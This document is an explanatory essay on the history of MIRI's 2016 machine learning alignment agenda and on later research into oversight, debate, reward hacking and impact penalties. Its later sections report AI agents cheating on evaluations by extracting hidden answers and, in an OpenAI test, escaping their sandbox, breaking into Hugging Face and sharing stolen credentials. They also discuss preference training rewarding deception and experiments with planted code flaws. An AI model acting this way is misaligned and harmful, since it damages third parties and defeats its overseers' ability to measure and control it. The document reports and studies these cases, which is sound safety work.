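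- The work had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review MIRI papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavorable.
- Training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising to him. A system needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of its killing the user, so it might not have to learn human judgment perfectly.

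Dewey asked whether MIRI's unusual style explained the lack of advocates. He thought something like this had happened with its decision theory, which he considered a significant advance in philosophy though few professional philosophers supported it. But he knew a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, and he had no comparable evidence for the rest of MIRI's theory. A commenter challenged his comparison with learning from people, suggesting that the newer approach might look better only because far fewer people had criticized it.

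Despite his doubts, Dewey wanted the work to continue at about the same scale, partly because few others would fund or pursue it. Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022) still described the work as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's advisers consistently preferred other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as value specification and corrigibility, which both belonged to the machine learning agenda. CHAI's researchers were also publishing on these topics. If MIRI had chosen its research to please its funder or academics, it would have had good reason to keep the machine learning agenda and cut back on agent foundations. It did the opposite, which is easier to explain if its leaders believed in the less popular work.

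Soares called Dewey's summary of the case decent but changed the claim about minor mistakes. He was concerned about early design choices that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision from the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He also did not expect developers to prove an AGI safe or remove every bug before running it. He thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was a system that did not work. Developers might also see that the system was misaligned but be unable to fix it in a reasonable time.

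In his reply, Soares gave the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful theory. He said MIRI studied logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will have to deal with it, not because MIRI had a specific accident in mind. He described a belief in understanding systems before building them, with proof as one way to reach that understanding.

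### Two bets against deep learning

In December 2021, a commenter on the essay *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) wrote that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost heavily. The essay's author, replying as a member of MIRI, agreed that it had bet against deep learning and said it had done so in two ways.

One bet was a forecast about which approach to AI would work. Before the rise of deep learning, Yudkowsky did not expect neural networks to be so important. He thought AI would reach milestones such as mastering Go through some other approach, unlike both neural networks and older AI based on explicit rules. AlphaGo showed that he was wrong.

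The other bet followed from MIRI's judgment that nobody could align deep learning in its existing form, however well it performed. MIRI looked for approaches that would be easier to align, even though it thought success unlikely. A Go program's strength doesn't show whether that judgment was right, because the program can play superbly without anyone knowing how to make a much more capable system safe. The author said it would be more relevant if MIRI had predicted that deep learning was too opaque to align and had turned out to be wrong.

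The failed forecast still matters, because people who underestimated what neural networks could do may also underestimate what researchers can do to make them safe. The failure also made it harder to persuade developers to adopt MIRI's alternative, since they would now have to give up a method that worked.

In the same exchange, the author explained that "not alignable" meant not alignable in the time available. Given enough time, the author thought, researchers could achieve almost any practical goal in computer science, including robustly aligning deep networks. The author was worried about the period just after someone builds AGI, when people might have at most a few years to prevent a catastrophe. The critic replied that AI developers should aim for systems slightly better aligned than humans, perhaps by copying the brain circuits behind empathy and testing the results in simulated worlds.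 The author agreed that an AGI as well aligned as a human would eliminate nearly all of the danger, but did not expect anyone to build one in time.

### The dispute over experiments

A month earlier, commenters on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation in which Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about the state of alignment research, had argued at length about MIRI's attitude to experiments. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, accused MIRI of contempt for experimental work and for anything other than decision theory and logic. He later apologized for his tone and asked readers to treat his judgments as impressions, but confirmed that he had seen MIRI this way, with slight exceptions.

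Rob Bensinger, who defended MIRI in the thread, denied that it objected to experiments as such. He accepted that MIRI thought little of most alignment work on mainstream machine learning, and that it had once put almost all of its research effort into agent foundations and similar topics.

Another commenter thought Bensinger did not realize how MIRI looked from outside. Most of its published research was on decision theory and logic. It had lowered the priority of its machine learning agenda, and the people working on that agenda had left. It also had a secret project involving Haskell programmers. Yudkowsky often said that nearly everyone working on machine learning was pursuing a dead end, except perhaps Chris Olah. The commenter knew of a few favorable remarks about experimental work, including one about Redwood Research, a newer group with close ties to MIRI, but thought someone could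 honestly reach Shimi's conclusion from this record.

That record is weaker evidence about the machine learning agenda than it may seem. The commenter knew that MIRI had cut the agenda back, but this does not show why MIRI did so. An organization that rejected experiments on principle could have left the same public record as one that tried eight difficult problems and made little progress.

A different participant suggested that the underlying disagreement between Shimi and Bensinger was about what MIRI would have done if other experiments had been available. If Shimi was right, MIRI would have rejected about the same share of experiments whatever their subject. Bensinger's view implied that MIRI would have welcomed most experiments if researchers had been running ones that gave Yudkowsky and Soares information about the alignment problem and had results the two could not easily predict.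 Bensinger praised this comment and said he now thought people disagreed about MIRI more than he had realized.

Another participant, who valued experiments more than MIRI did, predicted that its researchers would find almost any experimental result less informative than he would, and usually not worth the effort of obtaining. He expected them to find a few results at least as informative as he did, and offered to bet on specific cases. Bensinger agreed with the prediction but thought MIRI's general pessimism about alignment might explain part of it. He gave two further reasons. MIRI trusted its own reasoning from first principles more than most researchers did, so an experiment that confirmed what Yudkowsky already expected would teach him little. MIRI was also less willing to assume that patterns in existing AI would continue in AGI, so a surprising result might not teach him much either.

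Bensinger's explanation is the most convincing version of the argument that MIRI chose its method out of conviction, because it accounts for MIRI's low opinion of most experiments without assuming that MIRI rejected all of them. It also helps explain why MIRI could hire engineers to test its newer ideas in software. MIRI kept most of that work private, so outsiders cannot check whether those experiments were of the kind he described.

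Not everyone at MIRI shared the conviction, either. Shimi pointed out that Evan Hubinger, who worked there in 2021, thought it was possible to align AGI built with methods like existing ones. The claim that MIRI put theory first out of conviction therefore fits Soares and Yudkowsky better than it fits the whole staff.

### What the conviction predicts

A forecast about AGI explains MIRI's decision to assign half its researchers to machine learning better than the belief that safety needs theory does. Soares's version of that belief allows for some machine learning work as insurance, but the amount depends on how soon AGI seems likely to arrive and how closely it will resemble existing systems. Some of Taylor's colleagues had come to expect AGI sooner around the time the machine learning agenda began.

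Conviction makes the end of the agenda easier to explain. People who believe in the main program will return to it if the insurance produces little. Taylor's move in early 2017 fits this well. She left the machine learning problems for a problem with Solomonoff induction, which was one of her essay's examples of dangerous reasoning inside a subsystem and was central to the argument for agent foundations.

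However, the forecast that MIRI reported in April 2017 had made the insurance more valuable, because the risk it covered had grown. The doctrine reading has to explain why MIRI's leaders were willing to assign half the team to this insurance in May 2016 but let it lapse a year later. They may have become more pessimistic about deep learning, but Soares's 2016 post shows that he was already quite pessimistic. They may also have learned from a year of slow progress that the insurance was not worth much. In that case, the difficulty of the problems explains at least part of the decision that the doctrine reading attributes to belief.

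Taylor's own explanation does not supply what is missing, because her reasons for stopping did not include a belief that aligning machine learning systems was impossible.

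## The case that staffing, tractability and strategy decided it

Taylor gave up the machine learning agenda for practical reasons and out of personal taste, and the contingency reading explains MIRI's emphasis on theory in the same way. This reading combines claims about MIRI's staff, money and plans, and about the problems it could make progress on. Some of these claims have much better support than others.

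### A team of seven

In autumn 2016, MIRI employed six research fellows and one assistant research fellow. LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch had joined in 2015, the year before MIRI announced the machine learning agenda. A program this small can start when a few people arrive and stop when they leave or lose interest.

Soares described the origin of Taylor's program in much this way during the question session that MIRI (2016) held that October. When a participant remarked that MIRI's strategy had changed dramatically, Soares disagreed and called the program "a natural consequence of us bringing on new researchers with their own perspectives", not a shift in organizational strategy. Two months earlier he had called the agenda the biggest change to MIRI's research plans. Both statements can be true if MIRI let its researchers follow their own views of the problem. Soares said in the October session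 that the ideal MIRI researcher has such a view and chooses problems by it. If MIRI worked this way, the amount of theory it did depended largely on whom it employed.

MIRI also planned to expand the machine learning work, which it would have had little reason to do if it regarded the agenda as a token effort. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, said the next hires would be for both agendas. Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász had already signed on and would work more on agent foundations, so he hoped the next couple of people after them would be "on the ML side". MIRI planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers.

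MIRI had been looking for machine learning researchers, but at least two of the four new researchers it named in July 2017 worked on agent foundations. It is unclear whether MIRI failed to find suitable machine learning researchers or stopped looking.

People outside MIRI had doubted that its staff had the right skills for such work. In an October 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Jacob Steinhardt said he was not sure that mathematicians were the best people for MIRI's research. Late in 2016, a donor who had talked with MIRI's researchers over about three years wrote that their backgrounds were often not what an agenda more focused on machine learning would need. The donor meant this partly in MIRI's favor, since it suggested that MIRI was not keeping them from more important work elsewhere. But if the donor was right, MIRI had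 assigned half its team to a subject that many of its people were poorly prepared for.

Staffing explains the timing of the agenda well. It explains less about why MIRI did not replace the people who left.

### Money

MIRI's 2016 fundraiser had a basic target of $750,000. By the end of October, 251 donors had given $589,248, or about 79% of it. Further donations in November and December made up the difference, but MIRI said it was still fairly short of money and that gifts that winter would strongly affect its hiring in 2017 and 2018.

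The fundraiser also had higher targets of $1 million and $1.25 million, which would have allowed MIRI to contract with a larger group of researchers to begin work on logical induction and the machine learning agenda. Missing those targets may have left the machine learning agenda with less help, but it affected agent foundations in the same way, so a shortage of money does not explain why MIRI cut back one program and continued the other.

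The following year's surplus came too late to have caused the change. On December 27, 2017, MIRI (2017) announced that it had passed the third and last target of its new fundraiser and reached the $300,000 limit on gifts from a matching program. Taylor had published her reasons for stopping six months earlier.

With the surplus, MIRI could now afford to replace the researchers it had lost, which largely rules out lack of money as the reason the agenda did not recover. Either MIRI could not find the right people or it preferred to spend the money on something else. In 2018, it was appealing to software engineers to join its newer, mostly private research.

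### Problems with recognizable answers

In 2022, Yudkowsky explained MIRI's methods in reply to a critic who had complained that it relied heavily on logic and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems learn from data. He alluded to the old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street light because he can see better there, and said MIRI had done some of this deliberately. It did not think people searching in the dark were helping much, partly because they tended to continue until they found a bad solution they could not recognize as bad. MIRI also wanted to train people in areas where "sharp formal criteria" would expose a wrong answer, so that even inexperienced thinkers would accept the criticism. Another participant in the discussion wrote that this had been "explicitly the idea at the time".

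On this account, MIRI could have chosen logic and decision theory without believing they were the only path to safety. The explanation also fits the end of the machine learning agenda, because Taylor had found no clear mathematical standard for solutions to its problems. Without one, an inexperienced researcher often could not have told a mistake from progress.

The critic asked why MIRI had not moved on if the work was a training exercise. If MIRI had chosen the work out of despair, the critic thought it had despaired too soon, because earlier researchers had created game theory, information theory and the theory of computation from imprecise ideas and little data. The critic thought that working where progress was easiest had helped MIRI define several important problems but would not lead to their solutions.

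Yudkowsky's explanation is weak evidence about 2016 and 2017, because he gave it years later and did not mention the machine learning agenda. Soares had told Dewey that MIRI studied logical uncertainty because it was important. Both explanations could be true, since a problem can be important and also have answers that people can check.

The 2016 question session contains better evidence, because Soares spoke before the agenda had failed. The year before, he had named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In 2016 he added that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach without results of that kind, and that this had seemed a real possibility in 2015. Scott Garrabrant's logical induction had since produced what Soares considered serious progress on two or perhaps three of the five problems.

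So Soares's commitment to theory was conditional, by his own account, and theory had met the condition within about a year. MIRI released the result, logical induction, only a few months after half the team took up machine learning. A researcher with no strong views about method could have compared the two programs that winter and reasonably chosen agent foundations. But Soares said logical induction had not changed his strategy much, because the strategy already assumed that MIRI's mathematical intuitions were good.

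Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out another habit of MIRI's in *What just happened?* (2026), his retrospective on alignment research. In 2015, Soares had said that MIRI guided its work by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. This way of choosing problems leads naturally to idealized agents, because the details of how a system learns are among the first things a researcher would simplify away. It can produce a theoretical program even if nobody involved thinks experiments are useless.

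### The growth of other safety groups

The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 gave MIRI strategic reasons to start the machine learning agenda. Rob Bensinger said in the question session that one factor was the greater value of building links with machine learning researchers at OpenAI and Google, who were becoming more interested in long-term safety. The growing investment in AI also made AGI more likely to arrive early, so MIRI was giving somewhat more attention to research that would be useful in that case.

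The same growth could later have weakened the case for the agenda. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said MIRI's main contributions included research that academia and industry would not do by default. Soares said he would think MIRI less important if he became convinced that others would fill the gaps. Another participant asked why MIRI was moving toward machine learning if it looked for neglected work.

Taylor answered that her topics were quite neglected at the time, though she accepted that other researchers might eventually study some of them anyway. She thought other considerations outweighed this. If AGI came soon, safety researchers would have had less time to work, which made that scenario more neglected. Good initial research could give others something to build on. She also wanted theoretical tools for thinking about the rest of the problem, and said she would find it hard to think about alignment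 without considering how to train a system through feedback.

By 2016, OpenAI employed Christiano and Amodei, DeepMind had a safety team, and CHAI had begun publishing. An organization that focuses on neglected problems would have had a reason to leave machine learning to these groups. This is a plausible cause, but MIRI gave tractability as its reason.

### Did MIRI plan to build its own AI?

Wei Dai, an early cryptocurrency pioneer who has argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004, offered a different strategic explanation. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he wrote that around 2013 MIRI planned to build a world-altering "Friendly AI" itself. He repeated the claim in a 2026 comment on Ngo's retrospective and added that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have paid for this attempt.

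If Dai is right, MIRI's emphasis on theory may have followed from its plan for a small group to design AGI from scratch. Such a group needs a theory of how the system should reason. It has less need for ways to make another developer's neural networks safe, which was the aim of most of Taylor's agenda. Dai also thinks MIRI gave up the plan mainly because it learned how technically difficult alignment was, so tractability is still a large part of his explanation.

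When someone asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai gave three reasons. MIRI had stated the plan earlier, he could not find a clear retraction until much later, and Taylor had told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting people for a serious push toward AGI. The third reason is the most specific, but it rests on Dai's recollection of a private conversation. It also concerns the period after 2016, when MIRI was recruiting engineers, so it is weak evidence of why the agenda began.

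Other commenters disputed how important the plan had been. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, said MIRI's main strategy had nearly always been to make technical progress, create a large public field, and improve the judgment of the people who would make decisions about AGI. This commenter knew less about the four or five years when MIRI kept most research private, and said building an AI might have been more central then. Another recalled, though unsure of the date, that around 2016 MIRI changed its aim from an AI that would act on humanity's values to a limited one that could stabilize the world. Such a change would fit Taylor's agenda, which assumed an AI that carries out limited tasks.

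The older sources are ambiguous. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky described the mission as "just go do it", but also said the work did not have to happen in "MIRI's basement". He expected some project unusually concerned with safety, and had little hope of handing finished results to a careless one.

In October 2016, a participant in the question session asked whether MIRI would build its own AI or give its results to others, which was close to what Dai's critics wanted to know. Bourgon said the answer would depend on the results, but he expected the leading AI teams to adopt useful tools eagerly. Ideally, he said, the world would cooperate on AGI, perhaps through a single project. He did not mention an AI built by MIRI. He was speaking publicly during a fundraiser and could have left out a private ambition, but his answer is the most direct evidence from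 2016, and it does not support Dai.

Ngo at first thought Dai was probably overstating his case. But in a later part of *What just happened?*, he wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had used its pessimism about existing methods to justify trying to build AGI itself. He referred readers to Dai's comment, so this is not independent confirmation. Ngo also thought both MIRI and Christiano had neglected the possibility of using a theory of intelligence to align neural networks that others had built without one. If MIRI had taken this possibility more seriously, it might not have had to choose between its two agendas.

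Dai's claim is more convincing about 2013 and the period of private research than about the machine learning agenda. In 2016, MIRI was publishing its research problems, inviting outsiders to work on them, and planning to hire more people to do so.

### Founder effects and forecasts

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist whom MIRI used to pay, gave a less flattering explanation in December 2024. She respected MIRI's work and thought the broad aims of agent foundations were essential to any serious approach to alignment. But she said MIRI had suffered from founder effects, listened mostly to itself, engaged too little with earlier research, and been poorly organized. She also said it had looked "for nails instead of looking for hammers", presumably meaning that it chose problems to suit its tools when it should have looked for the tools its problems required.

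Kosoy had felt uncomfortable saying this while MIRI was paying her, although MIRI had never pressured her to keep quiet. Her criticism is credible partly because she shares MIRI's belief in theory. A founder effect would explain why MIRI used logic so much more than learning theory, which is also mathematical and closer to machine learning. The belief that safety needs theory cannot explain this, because it favors neither branch of mathematics. Her diagnosis is general, though, and she did not apply it to the machine learning agenda.

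Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, addressed another possible cause in 2025, saying that Yudkowsky had been fairly agnostic about how people would build AGI for as long as Sabien had followed his work. Yudkowsky had made some wrong guesses about neural networks, among others, but Sabien thought the case for concern had never depended on these guesses. He stressed that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority.

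Sabien's account seems to conflict with the 2021 admission by a member of MIRI that Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be so important. Both can be true if Yudkowsky held that expectation only loosely. The 2013 conversation gives this some support. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said the easiest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". His reason for favoring theory was therefore not that he expected machine learning to fail.

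This removes one motive for neglecting machine learning but strengthens another. Muehlhauser argued that people who cared about safety from the start would build something very different from the kluge. Sabien likewise said deep learning makes alignment harder, because developers grow such systems instead of constructing them from parts they understand. Both statements fit the view that MIRI acted on a conviction about which systems people could align, regardless of which ones it expected them to build.

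### Hiring as a form of conviction

Staffing may itself be a result of conviction. Leaders who believe that safety requires theory will hire people who are good at theory. Those people will make progress on theoretical problems and find other problems intractable. An observer might then attribute the organization's emphasis to its staff and to the difficulty of the alternatives, although the leaders' belief determined both.

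MIRI's hiring fits this description. In the question session, Taylor said its ideal researcher could take a thorny philosophical problem and formalize parts of it mathematically. Someone else at MIRI said it had decided against hiring a senior mathematician as a supervisor because its priority was people with "the right kinds of math/CS intuitions" for turning informal problems into formal ones, and seniority did not seem to predict those intuitions.

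The order of events also fits. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said he did not believe that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence that a superintelligent system would work. MIRI hired Soares and Benya Fallenstein in 2014, and Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Garrabrant in 2015. Everyone assigned to the machine learning agenda in May 2016 had therefore joined an organization whose founder already held strong views about method.

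Even in 2013, though, MIRI chose technical research partly to help it recruit, and not only out of conviction. Muehlhauser said his reasons for turning MIRI toward technical research were more varied than Yudkowsky's. He thought nobody else would do the work, but he had also noticed that technical research attracted very intelligent people more easily than strategy research did, and that academics took more interest in it.

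The objection is also much stronger when applied to MIRI's method than to its choice of subject. MIRI's hiring did not prevent Taylor from proposing an agenda about machine learning or Soares from giving it half the team, but it probably ensured that the people who took up the new subject would look for definitions and proofs. When the problems turned out not to suit purely theoretical work, few people at MIRI were likely to try another approach. Conviction could therefore have contributed to the agenda's failure even if nobody decided to end it on principle.

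Some kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

| Evidence | If conviction was decisive | If circumstances were decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for machine learning posts, 2016–2017 | MIRI rejected capable candidates | Few capable candidates applied |
| Hiring tests for the two agendas | The same test of mathematical taste for both | A different test for machine learning posts |
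| Internal plans from the winter of 2016–2017 | Leaders reduced the agenda while its team still wanted to continue | Leaders reduced it after the team lost interest or left |
| Response to a machine learning problem with a clear mathematical standard | Leaders still gave it low priority | Researchers took it up |

Most of this evidence could come only from MIRI. The question in the third row can already be partly answered, because Taylor turned to other problems months before she left. This favors the explanation based on circumstances, but it doesn't show what MIRI's leaders would have done if she had wanted to continue.

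The last row would be the most informative because it would distinguish a dislike of machine learning from a dislike of problems without a formal standard. Taylor's work on identifying ambiguity came closest to such a test because it defined success mathematically, though she gave it up as a likely dead end.

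## What became of the problems after 2016

MIRI said in 2018 that the problems in its machine learning agenda had so far proved less tractable than its other research, but it based that judgment on only about a year of work by a few people. Other researchers have since had ten years and far more capable systems to experiment on, so their results are better evidence of how hard the problems were.

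Most of these researchers set out to answer related questions rather than to solve the problems as MIRI had stated them, and they usually accepted a weaker standard of success. It is also hard to tell where they got their ideas, because a later method can resemble a 2016 proposal without being based on it. Citations and authors' own statements are better evidence of influence than resemblance is.

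### Oversight

In June 2017, the month in which MIRI's newsletter linked to Taylor's reasons for stopping, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an agent for tasks where nobody had written a reward function. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in its environment and learns to maximize a reward that a neural network predicts.
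2. A program selects pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and a person picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The network adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices.

If the network predicts total rewards of R₁ and R₂ for two clips, it expects the person to prefer clip 1 with probability

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

When clip 1 scores 2 points higher than clip 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 88%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the probability to 84%.

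People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and spent at most five hours on a task. This was enough for the agents to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games without seeing the real reward. Nobody knew how to write a good reward function for a backflip, but according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from 900 bits of feedback, the equivalent of 900 either-or choices. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback during training, because otherwise the agent exploited weaknesses in the predicted reward.

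There is good evidence that "Concrete Problems" influenced the 2017 paper. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both, and the 2017 paper cites "Concrete Problems" among the sources of concern about misaligned objectives. They and their co-authors also wrote that their method could be seen as an instance of CHAI's cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human may only state preferences. That places the method within CHAI's framework but does not show that they got the idea from it.

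Training on human preferences later became the dominant way to turn language models into assistants, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues noted in *AssistanceZero* (2025). They also pointed out its main weakness, that it can reward deception because a misleading answer may earn a high rating. MIRI had described much the same problem under the heading "informed oversight".

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with feedback that takes too much time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the problem as supervising systems whose abilities may exceed what people can evaluate. This is closer to MIRI's version, although the paper credits only "Concrete Problems" in its discussion of the problem.

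Debate is one of the main proposals for this harder problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. They proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with little computing time can settle a very large class of questions, including many it could not answer alone. Researchers then had to find out whether real models and judges behave anything like this.

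Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, both human and AI judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

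Consultancy looks worse than it needs to when the consultant is forced to defend an answer it would not choose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoided this by having a strong model solve a programming or logic problem and argue for its own solution. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study used 976 programming problems, 120 logic puzzles and five pairs of models.

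The researchers scored each judge by averaging its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the pairs, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no significant difference for the other two. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judges became less careful. One judge had checked the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

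A single criticism provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. Elasky and colleagues warned that five pairs are too few to establish a law. The problems they used also had answers that a computer could check, whereas people most need help with work that can't be checked this way, such as a research plan.

Which method works best also depends on the strength of the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average when models settled their disagreements step by step than when they debated. Two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with the collaborative method than with debate.

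Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability grows. They gave models Elo ratings, as used in chess, for general ability and for skill in four games between an overseer and an opponent. They also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed for the chain to succeed, so a chain of five steps with a 90% success rate each would succeed only 59% of the time.

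Engels and colleagues calculated a 51.7% chance of success in debate when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The chance was between 9.4% and 13.5% in the other games, which involved unmasking a hidden enemy, finding malicious code and containing a simulated AI. The chances fell further with stronger systems. For comparison, they cited a US standard for aircraft of less than one fatality per 100,000 hours. Even the debate figure may be too high, since it depends on the debaters opposing each other rather than cooperating to deceive the judge.

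In research on oversight, theorists proposed debate and identified the conditions under which it should work, and experimenters made preference training practical and found out when weak judges fail. Nobody has yet shown how to reliably supervise a system much more capable than its overseer.

### Reward hacking

By 2026, reward hacking was making it hard to measure what the best systems could do. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating, which it defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed.

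| METR's treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR noted the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

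The following month, reward hacking caused harm outside a test. OpenAI was evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on 898 tasks that required agents to exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped their isolated environment and searched for solutions online. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions, so they broke into its systems, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

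The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared tools and stolen credentials.

OpenAI then looked for the origins of this behavior in training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could test inputs on the original and compare the results. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, which it copied into its answer. Training rewarded this answer, which made such behavior more likely. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the incident.

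OpenAI reported that it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it had observed, but acknowledged that the problem was present "in all current frontier LLMs" (the most advanced large language models). In its early experiments, the instructions and software that accompany its public products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during these tasks, though this does not show that the underlying tendency has gone away.

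Most of the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described a separate 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from July 7 to July 13.

MIRI and "Concrete Problems" both predicted that more capable agents would find more exploits, and they seem to have been right. The remedies have been mostly experimental. Developers look for hacks, fix them, and monitor the text in which a model reasons before it answers. In its report, OpenAI referred to its own work from a decade earlier as an early account of the problem, so the incident does not show how much "Concrete Problems" influenced these remedies.

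MIRI had hoped for a more fundamental solution, which was to give a system goals about the world that it would have no reason to fake. The copied library shows why that is still difficult. The test measured whether the agent's program matched the original, and a copy matches perfectly. The designers wanted the agent to write the program rather than copy it, but a formal objective would have to distinguish writing from every kind of copying. OpenAI noted that the boundary is hard to draw even informally, since people often want a clever agent to find shortcuts.

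### Impact measures and mild optimization

The main difficulty with an impact measure in 2016 was deciding what counts as a change. In 2020, Alexander Turner and others proposed an answer called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer chooses several auxiliary goals, and AUP penalizes an action according to how much it changes the robot's ability to achieve them. This measures change without directly comparing states of the room.

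Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most the robot could achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let a₀ be a baseline action such as doing nothing. The robot maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀))

Suppose the auxiliary goals are arranging flowers in the vase and tidying the desk, and the robot could score 10 on each if it did nothing (all numbers here are invented). Driving through the vase reduces the first score to 0, which gives a penalty of 10/20, or 0.5. Going around leaves both scores unchanged, so there is no penalty. If λ is 4, and driving through the vase earns a reward of 10 while going around earns 9, then driving through is worth 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 and going around is worth 9. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, so it discourages a robot from acquiring power it does not need.

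AUP still needs a safe baseline, and doing nothing is not always safe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) names three further limitations: AUP requires calculating the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and does not guarantee a limit on how often harm will occur.

They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models. An action gets a large penalty if the overseers score it very differently from the baseline. After each action, the program changes λ by

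η × (ℓ − α)

where ℓ is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, α is the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, so λ stays level only if about one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α, whatever situations the agent meets. The proof assumes that the baseline is always harmless and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it.

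In the main experiment, an AI agent wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed each solution, and each model saw only four other files from the project. The baseline was the solution the agent had spent the least effort on.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
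|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty with a 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but with a 5% target, the agent solved only slightly more problems than it would have by always choosing the baseline. Oversight reduced performance less in a text adventure game, where a 15% target cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% and the agent earned about the same reward.

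Taylor and colleagues would probably not have accepted this guarantee, since they had rejected a related method, conformal prediction, for allowing too many errors. Overman and Bayati conceded that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The program also learns from a harmful action only after it has happened and someone has noticed the harm.

This line of research combines theory and experiment, and its citations partly document the influence of the 2016 programs. Overman and Bayati credited "Concrete Problems" with early proposals for penalizing side effects. They also cited Armstrong and Levinstein, whose proposal Taylor and colleagues had discussed, but did not mention MIRI's machine learning agenda in their review of earlier work.

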